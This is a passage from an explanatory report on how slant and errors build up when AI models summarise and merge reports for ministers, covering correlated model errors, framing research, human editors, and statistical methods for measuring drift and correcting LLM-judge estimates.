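A model that merges reports adds its own bias and noise to their average. If it passes on all the slant it receives and adds another 0.05, the merged summary has an expected slant of 0.10. If its own noise is also 0.3, the merged summary varies about as much as a single field report, because there is no other merged summary to average it with.

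Merging reports from different people or models can cancel out bias, but only to the extent that their biases run in opposite directions. If every office uses the same model, the merged report keeps that model's full bias. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the six newer models all made medical conclusions broader on balance, so an even mix of the six would still have a net change of +32 per 100 abstracts. Political lean may be easier to offset, since some models favoured the right and others the left when they merged news articles.

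### Do different models make different mistakes?

Tests with known answers show that models from different companies share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even if they came from different companies. After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more than two from different companies.

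Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ models is worth depends on $\bar\phi$, the average correlation between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

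With $\bar\phi$ = 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the noise in 100 merged reports were this correlated, merging would reduce it from 0.30 to 0.19, compared with 0.03 if the noise were independent.

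Human annotators did better, at 5.8 votes on the same material. But the comparison favours them, because their majority answer was treated as correct, so a mistake most annotators made wouldn't count as an error.

Choosing models from different families helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. They judged acceptance with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If both models accept a share $p$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

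$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, two models from the same family would both accept 9.8 per cent of them and two from different families 8.2 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent. In the actual tests, the shared error rate was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them with that probe, but 8.4 per cent within and 8.9 per cent across with another. Lower individual error rates can therefore matter as much as a change of family.

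These experiments gave every model the same questions, so they apply most directly to Downs's overlapping channels, where two offices report on the same homes. Branches of a hierarchy usually read different reports. The experiments also measured wrong answers rather than slant, and two models that make the same factual errors could still emphasize different things. Still, the results are a reason to measure whether a second model offsets the slant of the first before relying on it.

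### Bringing source passages back in

Merging can also spread factual errors, because the model at the next level may build on an invented detail in a chunk summary. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify such errors, though they scored only the final summaries and didn't track the errors from level to level.

To remedy this, they give the merging model passages from the original document. They tried three ways of choosing passages: a separate program that extracts important sentences, a search that uses the summary as its query, and citations the model adds to its own summary. The passages either supported the lower-level summaries or replaced them. They tested every combination with two Llama 3.1 models on 151 sets of American court documents and 194 novels.

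Using extracted sentences as support for the summaries worked best overall. With the larger model, this raised agreement with the facts in expert summaries from 48.2 to 49.7 for the court documents and from 42.2 to 45.6 for the novels. Replacing the summaries with passages lowered the score for novels by around 20 points, because the passages often described one event at length and left less room for others.

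Ou and Lapata also checked every claim in the summaries of one novel by hand. With supporting passages, 72.7 per cent of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1 per cent for ordinary merging and 48.8 per cent when passages replaced the summaries being merged. Judging from the percentages, the summaries from the first two methods probably contained only 22 or 44 claims each, so the improvement over ordinary merging is only a few claims.

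Merging doesn't always make a summary worse. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025) found that organizing medical findings into a hierarchy generally preserved accuracy and coverage. Experts compared random pairs of summaries from several systems. They preferred Mistral-7B's step-by-step merged summaries in 58 per cent of comparisons and its ordinary summaries in 36 per cent. But they judged the merged summaries more relevant to the topic in 27 per cent of comparisons, against 40 per cent for the ordinary ones. The model is old and small, and experts had sorted the findings into categories beforehand.

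Akay, Kartal and colleagues' *SPD-RAG* (2026) assigned a separate AI agent to each document and merged the agents' findings. On 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers, the system scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for one model that read everything at once, and cost 38 per cent as much. Merging may not account for the whole difference in scores, because the document agents used a cheaper model and searched for relevant passages instead of reading each document in full. The findings also needed only one round of merging, so the test doesn't show what several rounds would do.

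The method of choosing passages affects slant more than the number of passages does. If version A is the search query, the search will probably return the staffing figures and miss the fire door. A separate extraction program could find the door, but Ou and Lapata trained theirs on summaries written by Llama, so it may have learned some of Llama's tendencies. At higher levels, their system chooses only from passages it selected lower down, so the model would need to search the inspection reports again to recover a finding that the first selection missed.

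## What readers and reviewing officials do with a slanted summary

Slant matters to a ministry if it changes a decision. Whether it does depends on the minister who reads the final note and on the officials below the minister, who may edit an AI draft before passing it on.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die; under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody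 would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

According to Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives their later estimate of this curve, in which the value of $x$ lives is proportional to $x^{0.88}$. Ignoring the theory's adjustments for how people perceive probabilities, the comparison is

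$$\left(\tfrac{200}{600}\right)^{0.88}\approx 0.38>\tfrac{1}{3},\qquad \left(\tfrac{400}{600}\right)^{0.88}\approx 0.70>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Saving 200 people for certain feels 38 per cent as good as saving 600, so people prefer it to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But 400 certain deaths feel 70 per cent as bad as 600, so people would rather take a two-in-three chance that all 600 die.

Later experiments found the same reversal, but smaller. The table shows how many people chose the certain option. Its last two rows come from *Online panels in social science research*, which repeated the problem with people recruited online.

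| Experiment | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| More than 40 similar experiments, combined in 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7 |
| Members of Prime Panels who passed a screening test | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6 |

Researchers often report such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Kühberger estimates the effect in the disease problem at about 0.6, roughly the difference between success rates of 36 and 64 per cent. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries gave a similar figure. The effect varies with the task, from 0.16 to 0.91 in one analysis.

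The Ashgrove summaries use a simpler kind of wording, which describes one attribute either positively ("nine in ten complete") or negatively ("one in ten lacked a signature"). Kühberger knows of only one meta-analysis of such wording, which statistically combined 25 studies of food. Positive wording improved people's attitudes considerably (*d* = 0.82) but hardly changed what they intended to do (*d* = 0.05). A director might therefore think better of a home after reading version A and still order the same return visit.

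Framing can also depend on which choices a summary presents together. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people faced two decisions about money, and 73 per cent chose a certain gain in one and a gamble in the other. Together, those choices gave a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair had the same odds but was $10 better either way. When the researchers showed the totals to a new group, all 86 people chose the better pair. A minister who receives a separate note on each decision may miss how the choices combine, which a single note would make obvious.

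### Emphasis frames and competing accounts

Summaries mostly produce emphasis frames, whose effects are harder to measure. In the disease problem, the two descriptions are equivalent, so any difference in choices comes from the wording. But versions A and B of the Ashgrove summary contain different facts. If readers of B ask about the fire door and readers of A don't, both groups may be responding sensibly to what they know. Comparing only these two groups can't separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of information. It would be better to compare them with people who have read the whole inspection report.

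In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames. Someone who hears both that a policy will help children and that it will be expensive can weigh one claim against the other.

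A minister at the top of a chain may have less protection than those citizens, because opposing parties and newspapers give voters competing frames, while a minister may see only one account of a care home. The negligible effect on behaviour may not hold for officials either, because voters can change their minds without doing anything, but an official who receives a briefing often has to approve or refuse something.

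How much readers trust a summary reveals little about which way it leans. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 1,200 people saw AI summaries that emphasized either harms or health benefits. They rated the summaries about harms as somewhat more useful, but trusted both kinds about equally. Moving the summary from the top to the middle of the page did not significantly change their trust. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, readers found some relayed texts more credible than the originals.

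### Officials and politicians

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from framing. Tversky and Kahneman found the reversal in university faculty and physicians as well as students. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found that decisions by staff of the World Bank and the British government's Department for International Development also depended on whether outcomes appeared as gains or losses. The same staff interpreted data less accurately when it conflicted with their political views. In another experiment, discussion among colleagues seemed to reduce some of these biases, so a briefing read by several people might do less damage than one read alone.

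Elected politicians are no less susceptible to framing. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2018). Framing strongly affected how willing the politicians were to take risks. They were also at least as prone as other people to several common errors, and were more likely, for example, to continue with a failing course of action because they had already invested in it.

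These experiments used short, invented problems that were already framed. Real officials can ask questions, consult colleagues and delay a decision, but the experiments don't show how often they do so when a summary looks complete.

### Decisions based on compressed financial reports

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* tests whether a summary leads to the same decision as its source, which is closer to the comparison a ministry needs. The researchers used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4 per cent of its original length.

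The decision-makers were two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, not human investors. Each read the original and the compressed text and gave probabilities that the outlook was bearish (bad for the share price), neutral or bullish (good). If $\hat v_s$ is the likeliest label after reading the source and $\hat v_c$ the likeliest after reading the summary, the flip rate for $N$ documents is

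$$\text{Flip}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat v_c^{(i)}\neq\hat v_s^{(i)}\right).$$

Models sometimes change their answer when they read the same text twice, so the researchers also measured how often this happens. The table gives flip rates in per cent, averaged over the two decision models.

| Text that the decision model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
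| Summary from an ordinary prompt | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| Separate summaries of each chunk, joined together | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Summary from a prompt to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| The better supported of two summaries, after checks against the source | 19.5 | 19.9 |

An ordinary summary of a filing changed the decision nearly a third of the time, more than four times as often as rereading did. In a smaller test, longer summaries of up to 40 bullet points moved the probabilities less, but the decision still changed much more often than it did on rereading.

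Missing context explains some of the flipped decisions. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the ordinary summaries. When the researchers put the omitted context back into summaries that had flipped a decision, they restored the original decision in 37 per cent of cases. Adding the same number of randomly chosen or routine facts restored it in 16 to 19 per cent.

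Summaries from some models made decisions more bearish, while summaries from others made them more bullish. Two summaries of the same document by different models led to the same decision only about 75 per cent of the time. A department that switched models could therefore get different advice from the same reports.

The researchers suggest such losses could grow over several steps, but they compressed each text only once before the decision. Human analysts might change their minds less often, because they know the companies and can notice when an expected caveat is missing, or they might trust a fluent summary too much. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

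### People who read AI summaries of reviews

In the published version of their research on changes of tone, Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the originals. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more.

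UC San Diego describes this as customers being 32 per cent more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60 per cent more likely. The result shows a bad case rather than a typical one. Alessa and colleagues told their paper's reviewers that they used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. In their earlier tests, GPT-3.5-turbo did this in 4 per cent of product reviews. If each such change raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points, the average increase over all reviews would be about 1.3 points, before counting the summaries that made a review sound worse.

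The experiment also had no group that read a short, faithful summary. Some of the difference could come from brevity or smoother writing, which might make a product more appealing regardless of slant. Officials may also read more carefully than shoppers, because a decision not to inspect a care home is harder to reverse than a choice of headset.

### The official who edits an AI draft

In many offices, a person edits the model's draft before sending it on, which makes that person another layer. An official who removes 40 per cent of the slant in a draft has a carry-over of 0.6, while one who corrects only the spelling has a carry-over of 1.

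Experts may leave a slanted summary largely unchanged. Alessa and colleagues cite research by Choi and colleagues (2024), in which experts working with policy documents accepted a model's suggestions without much revision. Light revision can be reasonable if the draft is good, but an editor may also see no obvious reason to change a slanted one.

The editor's task matters too. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), people revised ten AI summaries to suit a particular audience. The original article was on the same page, but they didn't need it for the task. Similarly, an official who has to make a draft suitable for the minister can do so without opening the inspection report, even if it is attached.

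Editors can also absorb a model's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, participants judged whether the faces in a group looked, on average, more sad or more happy. They were slightly biased toward answering "sad", and an algorithm trained on their answers was more biased. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers gradually became more likely to answer "sad". The bias grew more than when people interacted with other people, and participants often didn't realize how much the algorithm had influenced them. An accurate algorithm improved people's judgements.

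Only part of that loop exists in a ministry, because its model doesn't normally learn from each official's edits, whereas the algorithm was trained on biased answers. But officials who read a model's summaries every day could come to see the points those summaries emphasize as the important ones, and then leave out the same things in their own reports. Their slant would no longer be independent of the model's, so the two would be less likely to offset each other. However, judging faces is very different from editing a briefing, and no experiment here followed officials over months of such work.

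### When an editor reduces slant

An editor needs the source to restore omitted facts, and some evidence suggests that more information also weakens a frame. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students made a risky choice described as gains or losses and could open information cards first. Decisions made after opening at most one card differed by 19 points between the two wordings, while those made after opening more showed no clear difference. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful and less susceptible to framing anyway.

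The same cards had less effect on AI models. The difference between the wordings fell within 10 points in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and differences of 28 to 66 points remained for two models. A model that checks another model's summary may therefore need more than access to the documents.

Access to the original documents also does little if the editor looks only for errors. When people in Jagiello and Hills's nuclear chains received the originals, their messages had fewer distortions but stayed negative. In the financial experiment, a model looked for omissions and for claims stronger than the source's, which is closer to what an official would need to do. Using this check to choose the better of two summaries reduced flips by 2.0 percentage points for filings and 3.7 for earnings calls, compared with choosing at random. Most of the improvement over the ordinary prompt came from telling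 the models to keep the context when they wrote the summaries.

An editor can correct some slants simply by stating both sides of a figure. Kühberger reports an experiment in which the political scientist James Druckman did this for the certain option in the disease problem, stating that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. For Ashgrove House, the editor can write that 36 medication records were complete and 4 lacked a signature. This works for equivalence frames, but no similar rule exists for deciding which omitted findings to restore.

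More time probably helps as well. In some of the experiments Kühberger reviews, framing effects were larger when people had to decide quickly and smaller when they had to think the problem through. Thinking style had no consistent influence, and skill with numbers had little. A department may therefore gain more by giving reviewers an extra half-hour than by selecting reviewers who reason well.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about a case makes readers less susceptible to slant. According to Kühberger, positive or negative wording matters less, or not at all, once people have tried a product themselves, so an official who has visited Ashgrove House might rely less on how a summary describes it. But in Jagiello and Hills's chains, the message still influenced people who knew more about a topic. The results may differ because direct experience gives people facts about the particular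 case, whereas general knowledge of nuclear power doesn't tell them what a message has left out.

### When an editor adds to it

An editor without the source can change the tone but has to guess which way. If version A looks too favourable, adding "some concerns remain" would make it sound more balanced without telling the minister about the fire door. The same phrase could also make an accurate report of a good home too gloomy.

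An editor who agrees with the slant may strengthen it. For example, an editor who already believes the home is well run might change "largely in order" to "in good order", which would give that layer a carry-over above 1. An editor whose career would benefit from the slant might do the same.

Shortening a summary further is risky even when the editor means well. In early trials for *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, an AI agent checked summaries against the source and then edited them. Its edits tended to remove the context readers needed to interpret the facts, and the summaries became worse guides to the original decision. The researchers then restricted the agent to choosing between complete summaries. A human editor who trims a draft to fit one page could remove the same kind of context.

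The effect of an editor also depends on their position in the chain. Suppose three model layers each add 0.05 towards reassuring, on the scale from −1 to +1, and pass on all the slant they receive. Without an editor, the note ends at 0.15. An editor who removes 60 per cent of the slant after the first layer reduces it from 0.05 to 0.02, but the next two layers raise it to 0.12. The same editor working after the third layer would reduce it from 0.15 to 0.06.

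That favours editing near the top, but editors there usually know less about each case. A regional briefing may combine reports on 60 homes, and the editor is unlikely to open them all. If the editor at the top could remove only 20 per cent of the slant, the note's slant would end at 0.12, the same as with the editor at the bottom. An early editor also has the best chance of noticing that the draft omits the fire door, although a later summary may still leave it out.

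## Measurements that would detect the drift

An editor who can't see the slant in a draft could still learn about it from test results if the department tests for slant. Researchers designed most scores for AI summaries to catch garbled or invented content, so a slanted summary can do well on all of them.

### Why the usual scores miss slant

Word-overlap scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR measure how many words or short phrases two texts share. One simple version divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts. The table gives this score for two rewrites of the manager's explanation for the unanswered call bells, "A faulty panel may have been the cause".

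| Rewrite | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty panel was the cause | 2 × 5 / (8 + 6) | 0.71 |
| A broken panel might have been the reason | 2 × 5 / (8 + 8) | 0.63 |

The first rewrite turns a suggestion into a finding, yet it scores higher than the second, which keeps the meaning. In a longer text, one missing "may" would hardly change the score. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) reports that these scores don't track people's judgements of whether a summary is factually correct, and factual errors are easier to detect than slant.

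Semantic similarity compares embeddings instead of words, so replacing a word with a synonym barely lowers the score. Dropping a caveat barely lowers it either, because the sentence is still about the same thing without its hedge. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite research findings repeatedly, similarity to the original fell a little with each rewrite but stayed high. It was about the same for plain paraphrases and news rewrites, although the news rewrites changed the certainty of far more sentences.

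Factual-consistency scores come closer, but they check only what the summary contains. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), a model writes questions about the summary, answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. Omissions don't lower the score as long as everything in the summary comes from the source. Versions A and B of the Ashgrove summary would both get full marks, because version A doesn't mention the fire door and the model would therefore write no question about it.

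### Which text to compare with

Even a good measure can mislead if it compares each layer only with the one below. With a per-layer bias of 0.05 and a carry-over of 0.8, the values used in the earlier tables, the two comparisons give opposite impressions:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the layer below | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Slant against the source | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.122 | 0.148 |

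An auditor who looked only at the first row would think the chain was stabilizing, and an alarm set at 0.06 would never go off. But the slant in the minister's note would have reached three times the amount the first layer added.

Similarity scores between successive summaries are even less informative about the total drift. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, so a score of 0.95 means an angle of about 18 degrees. Four such steps in the same direction add up to 73 degrees, which is a similarity of only 0.30 to the source. But the steps can also partly cancel out or even lead back to the starting point, so after four scores of 0.95 the similarity to the source can be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.

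Similarity scores may also rise at later layers simply because a model changes its own kind of prose less. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI text, reports an average similarity of 0.886 between human texts and their AI rewrites, and of 0.949 between AI-written texts and a second version by the same model. The two averages come from different starting texts rather than from two steps of one chain. Still, a rise in the score from layer 1 to layer 2 wouldn't by itself show that layer 2 is more careful.

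*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* calculates each text's similarity to both the previous text and the original, but its main figures show only the comparison with the previous text. With the temperature at zero, those scores soon level off because the chains fall into short cycles. A chain that moved steadily away from its source could produce the same flat line. In practice, paraphrasing chains often stay close to the original overall. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), similarity to the original dropped at the first paraphrase and then mostly held steady. But losing a caveat barely changes a similarity score, so a steady score gives little assurance that slant isn't building up.

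A third possible baseline is a summary written by a person, which Pastorino and Moosavi used in FIFO. It is useful for testing whether a model frames more than the writer it would replace, but it can't be used to measure drift because the human summary may be slanted too.

The department should therefore score the summary at every layer against the source. Subtracting each layer's score from the next one's then shows where the slant entered, so the department can drop the comparison with the layer below without losing information. This takes more work when summaries are merged. The source of a regional briefing is all 60 inspection reports beneath it, and someone has to work out from them what a fair account of the region would include, such as the number of homes in poor condition.

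### Measures that show direction

**Claim survival** reverses the factual-consistency test by taking the questions from the source. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* already does this, using questions that a reader can answer only from one particular claim. To measure slant, people would also label each claim as favourable, unfavourable or neutral before they see any summary. Suppose they find five favourable claims in the Ashgrove report (complete records, staffing, the replaced panel, the kitchen and the absence of harm) and three unfavourable ones (missing signatures, call bells and the fire door).

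| | Favourable claims that survive | Unfavourable claims that survive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | +27 points |
| Version B | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | −80 points |

The measure counts the missing signatures as included in Version A because a reader can work them out from "nine in ten complete". It therefore ignores equivalence framing, as well as the order of the claims and changes in tone. It also depends on how people label the claims. The home had reported the fire door to its contractor in January, which one labeller might see as responsible and another as two months of delay.

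Guessing can shrink the measured difference between survival rates. If each question has four possible answers, random guessing gets about a quarter of them right, so survival rates of 80 and 60 per cent would appear as 85 and 70. Adding the option "the text doesn't say" helps. Asking the questions without any text also helps, because it shows which ones a model can answer from background knowledge, which may include the fact that most kitchens pass their hygiene checks.

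**Signed framing scores** can detect wording and order. The simplest ones count loaded words. *NeuS* (2022), a project on neutral news summaries, measures the polarity of a summary's words but ignores any word that also appears in a neutral reference text. "Riot" doesn't count as framing if the neutral account calls the event a riot. A department could use the source as the reference, so that a gloomy summary of a gloomy report wouldn't count as slanted. But version A would score close to zero, because nearly all its words come from the inspection report. To detect emphasis, a person or an LLM judge has to read the source and the summary together and rate the difference from −1 to +1.

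A judge that labels texts as framed may be influenced by their length. In FIFO, the texts labelled as framed were on average 77 per cent longer than the others, although length correlated only weakly with the label (0.19). Texts get shorter as they go up a hierarchy, so a judge that finds less framing in short texts could report a decline in framing that didn't happen.

**Pairwise certainty** measures changes in hedging. The judge that Belem and colleagues built compares two texts directly, so a department could give it the source and the minister's note. It would still miss doubtful findings that a layer has dropped. It is also inconsistent in close cases. When the researchers reversed the order of the texts, its two answers conflicted in 7 to 13 per cent of paraphrased pairs and 10 to 18 per cent of news pairs, depending on the model that wrote the text. A stronger model that reviewed these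 conflicts judged half of them to be ties and couldn't settle another third, which supports counting them as ties.

To measure how far certainty moves along a chain, and not just how many sentences gain it, a department could borrow the method that Belem and colleagues used to rank their source sentences. A Bradley–Terry model gives each text $i$ a strength $\lambda_i$ and, in its simplest form, assumes that the judge finds text $i$ more certain than text $j$ with probability

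$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

If the judge repeatedly compares the source and all four layers with one another across many reports, the fitted strengths place the five stages on a single scale.

**Transition matrices** suit judgements that fall into categories, such as a recommendation to act, wait or do nothing. They need a lot of data. Liu and colleagues ran 56,000 trials per model. A department can use three categories and fewer texts, but even with 100 texts in a category, an estimated probability of 30 per cent has a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

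A single figure taken from the matrix can mislead. The preservation rate in *Stance Drift* gives all five positions equal weight, which makes it 59 per cent for GPT-5.4. Suppose that 60 per cent of a ministry's recommendations are moderate, split evenly between agreement and disagreement, while 20 per cent are neutral and 10 per cent lie at each extreme. With the same matrix, the rate falls to 42 per cent, because GPT-5.4 preserves moderate positions so badly. Nor does the rate have a direction. To get one, number the categories from alarming to reassuring, let $w_i$ be the share of sources in category $i$ and $T_{ij}$ the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, and calculate the average move:

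$$\sum_i w_i \sum_j (j-i)\,T_{ij}.$$

Multiplying one layer's matrix to estimate the rest may be inaccurate, so a department should run at least two layers and check that the squared matrix matches the result. *Markovian Generation Chains* tested a similar method on rephrased sentences. It fitted a matrix to the first half of each 500-step chain and used the matrix's long-run distribution to predict how often each sentence would appear in the second half. The prediction put 31 to 41 per cent of the probability in the wrong place, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for assuming that the second half would look like the first. Whole sentences are much harder to predict than three categories, so the error may be smaller here.

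**A reader test** measures whether the drift changes decisions. One group of officials reads the source, another reads only the top summary, and both decide whether to order an early inspection. The test captures the combined effect of selection, wording and order, but doesn't show how much each contributed. Officials who read the same report will disagree, so the groups have to be large. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 390 readers in each group, spread over many reports. A third group should read a short summary made directly from the source, because shortening alone might change decisions. AI readers would be cheaper, but a missing caveat may affect their decisions differently.

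### Correcting the judge's mistakes

Most of these measures rely on an LLM judge, and judges make mistakes. In FIFO, Pastorino and Moosavi checked a jury of models against 320 expert labels. The expert agreed with 77.8 per cent of the jury's "framed" labels, but considered 16.3 per cent of the summaries it had labelled "not framed" to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each of the jury's "framed" labels as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163, and averaged these weights.

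The method works for a set of texts in which framing is as common as it was among those 320. It fails when framing becomes more or less common, and a chain that adds framing does exactly that. To see why, it helps to describe the judge by two other rates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly framed texts that it calls framed, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of unframed texts that it calls not framed. If a share $\pi$ of texts is truly framed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a "framed" label is right:

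$$\frac{\pi q_1}{\pi q_1+(1-\pi)(1-q_0)}.$$

The published agreement between jury and expert (a kappa of 0.616) fits a sample in which the jury called about half the summaries framed. If so, about 47 per cent were truly framed, and the jury had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.79. The same jury's "framed" labels would be right only half the time if 20 per cent of texts were framed, and 94 per cent of the time if 80 per cent were, so the weight of 0.778 is correct only when about half the texts are framed.

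Suppose framing rises by 10 percentage points at each layer, and the jury's sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

| Share of framed texts, in per cent | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Jury's raw labels | 39.5 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 58.0 | 18.5 |
| With FIFO's weights | 40.6 | 44.4 | 48.2 | 52.0 | 11.4 |

FIFO's weights recover little more than a third of the rise and do worse than no correction. They pull every estimate towards 47 per cent, the level in the sample they came from. The weights probably also shrank the differences between models in Pastorino and Moosavi's comparison, since Pastorino and Moosavi mention that the unweighted results showed larger differences. If so, large models frame more than people do by a wider margin than they reported.

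The remedy is to work backwards from sensitivity and specificity. The share of texts that the judge calls framed is

$$p=\pi q_1+(1-\pi)(1-q_0),$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

At layer 4, this is (0.580 + 0.790 − 1) / 0.617, or 60 per cent. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a judge with fixed error rates when the true share differed between the expert-labelled sample and the texts under test. Weights of FIFO's type and two other methods gave biased results, but this correction didn't.

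*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The corrected share of similar pairs was therefore (*p* − 0.032) / 0.840, where *p* is the share GPT-5.4 called similar. If it had called 10 per cent of all pairs similar, the corrected share would have been about 8 per cent.

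The corrected share is less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\pi^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of texts the judge labelled, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of unframed and framed texts in the expert's sample. With 1,000 texts at layer 4 and FIFO's 320 expert labels, the 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the expert had labelled 320 of the layer 4 texts directly, the margin would have been about 5 points, with no judge involved. Lee and colleagues found the same on a benchmark of chatbot answers, where none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat spending the human labels on the test itself. The judge starts to pay off when the expert's time has to cover several layers. Spread over four of them,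 320 labels leave 80 each and a margin of 11 points.

That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same at every layer. They may change, because a one-line note gives the judge less information than a 40-word report. If framing stays at 50 per cent but the judge's specificity drops from 0.79 at layer 1 to 0.70 at layer 4, correcting both layers with the layer 1 rates would show a false rise of 7 points.

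In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied judges that graded answers from two models. He summarized a judge's quality as $J = q_0+q_1-1$, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. A correction that used the same rates for both models could give a confident negative difference when the true difference was positive, because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch in the rates. Fiedler recommends checking that $J$ is large enough and that it doesn't differ between the models being compared. In a chain of summaries, this check requires some expert labels from every layer.

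If a judge never finds anything, no formula can correct its results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in one batch of customer transactions handled by AI agents. A rate of zero might mean that there were no failures or that the judge couldn't detect them, and only human labels can settle which. If a department knew that its judge caught one slanted summary in five, and the judge found none among 300, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent. An easy precaution is to plant some slanted summaries, for instance by deleting the mention of the fire door from a fair one, and count how many the judge catches.

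### Swapped sources and a one-step summary

To test the whole chain, the department needs source reports whose content it controls. For each report, someone writes a second version of the same length and in the same order, but with the favourable and unfavourable content swapped. In the swapped version of the Ashgrove report, 4 of the 40 records are complete and 36 lack a signature, the kitchen fails its hygiene check, and the fire doors all close. Both versions go through the same chain, and raters score each summary against its own source.

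Let $x_F$ be the slant that the mostly favourable twin acquires and $x_U$ the slant of the mostly unfavourable one. Their average,

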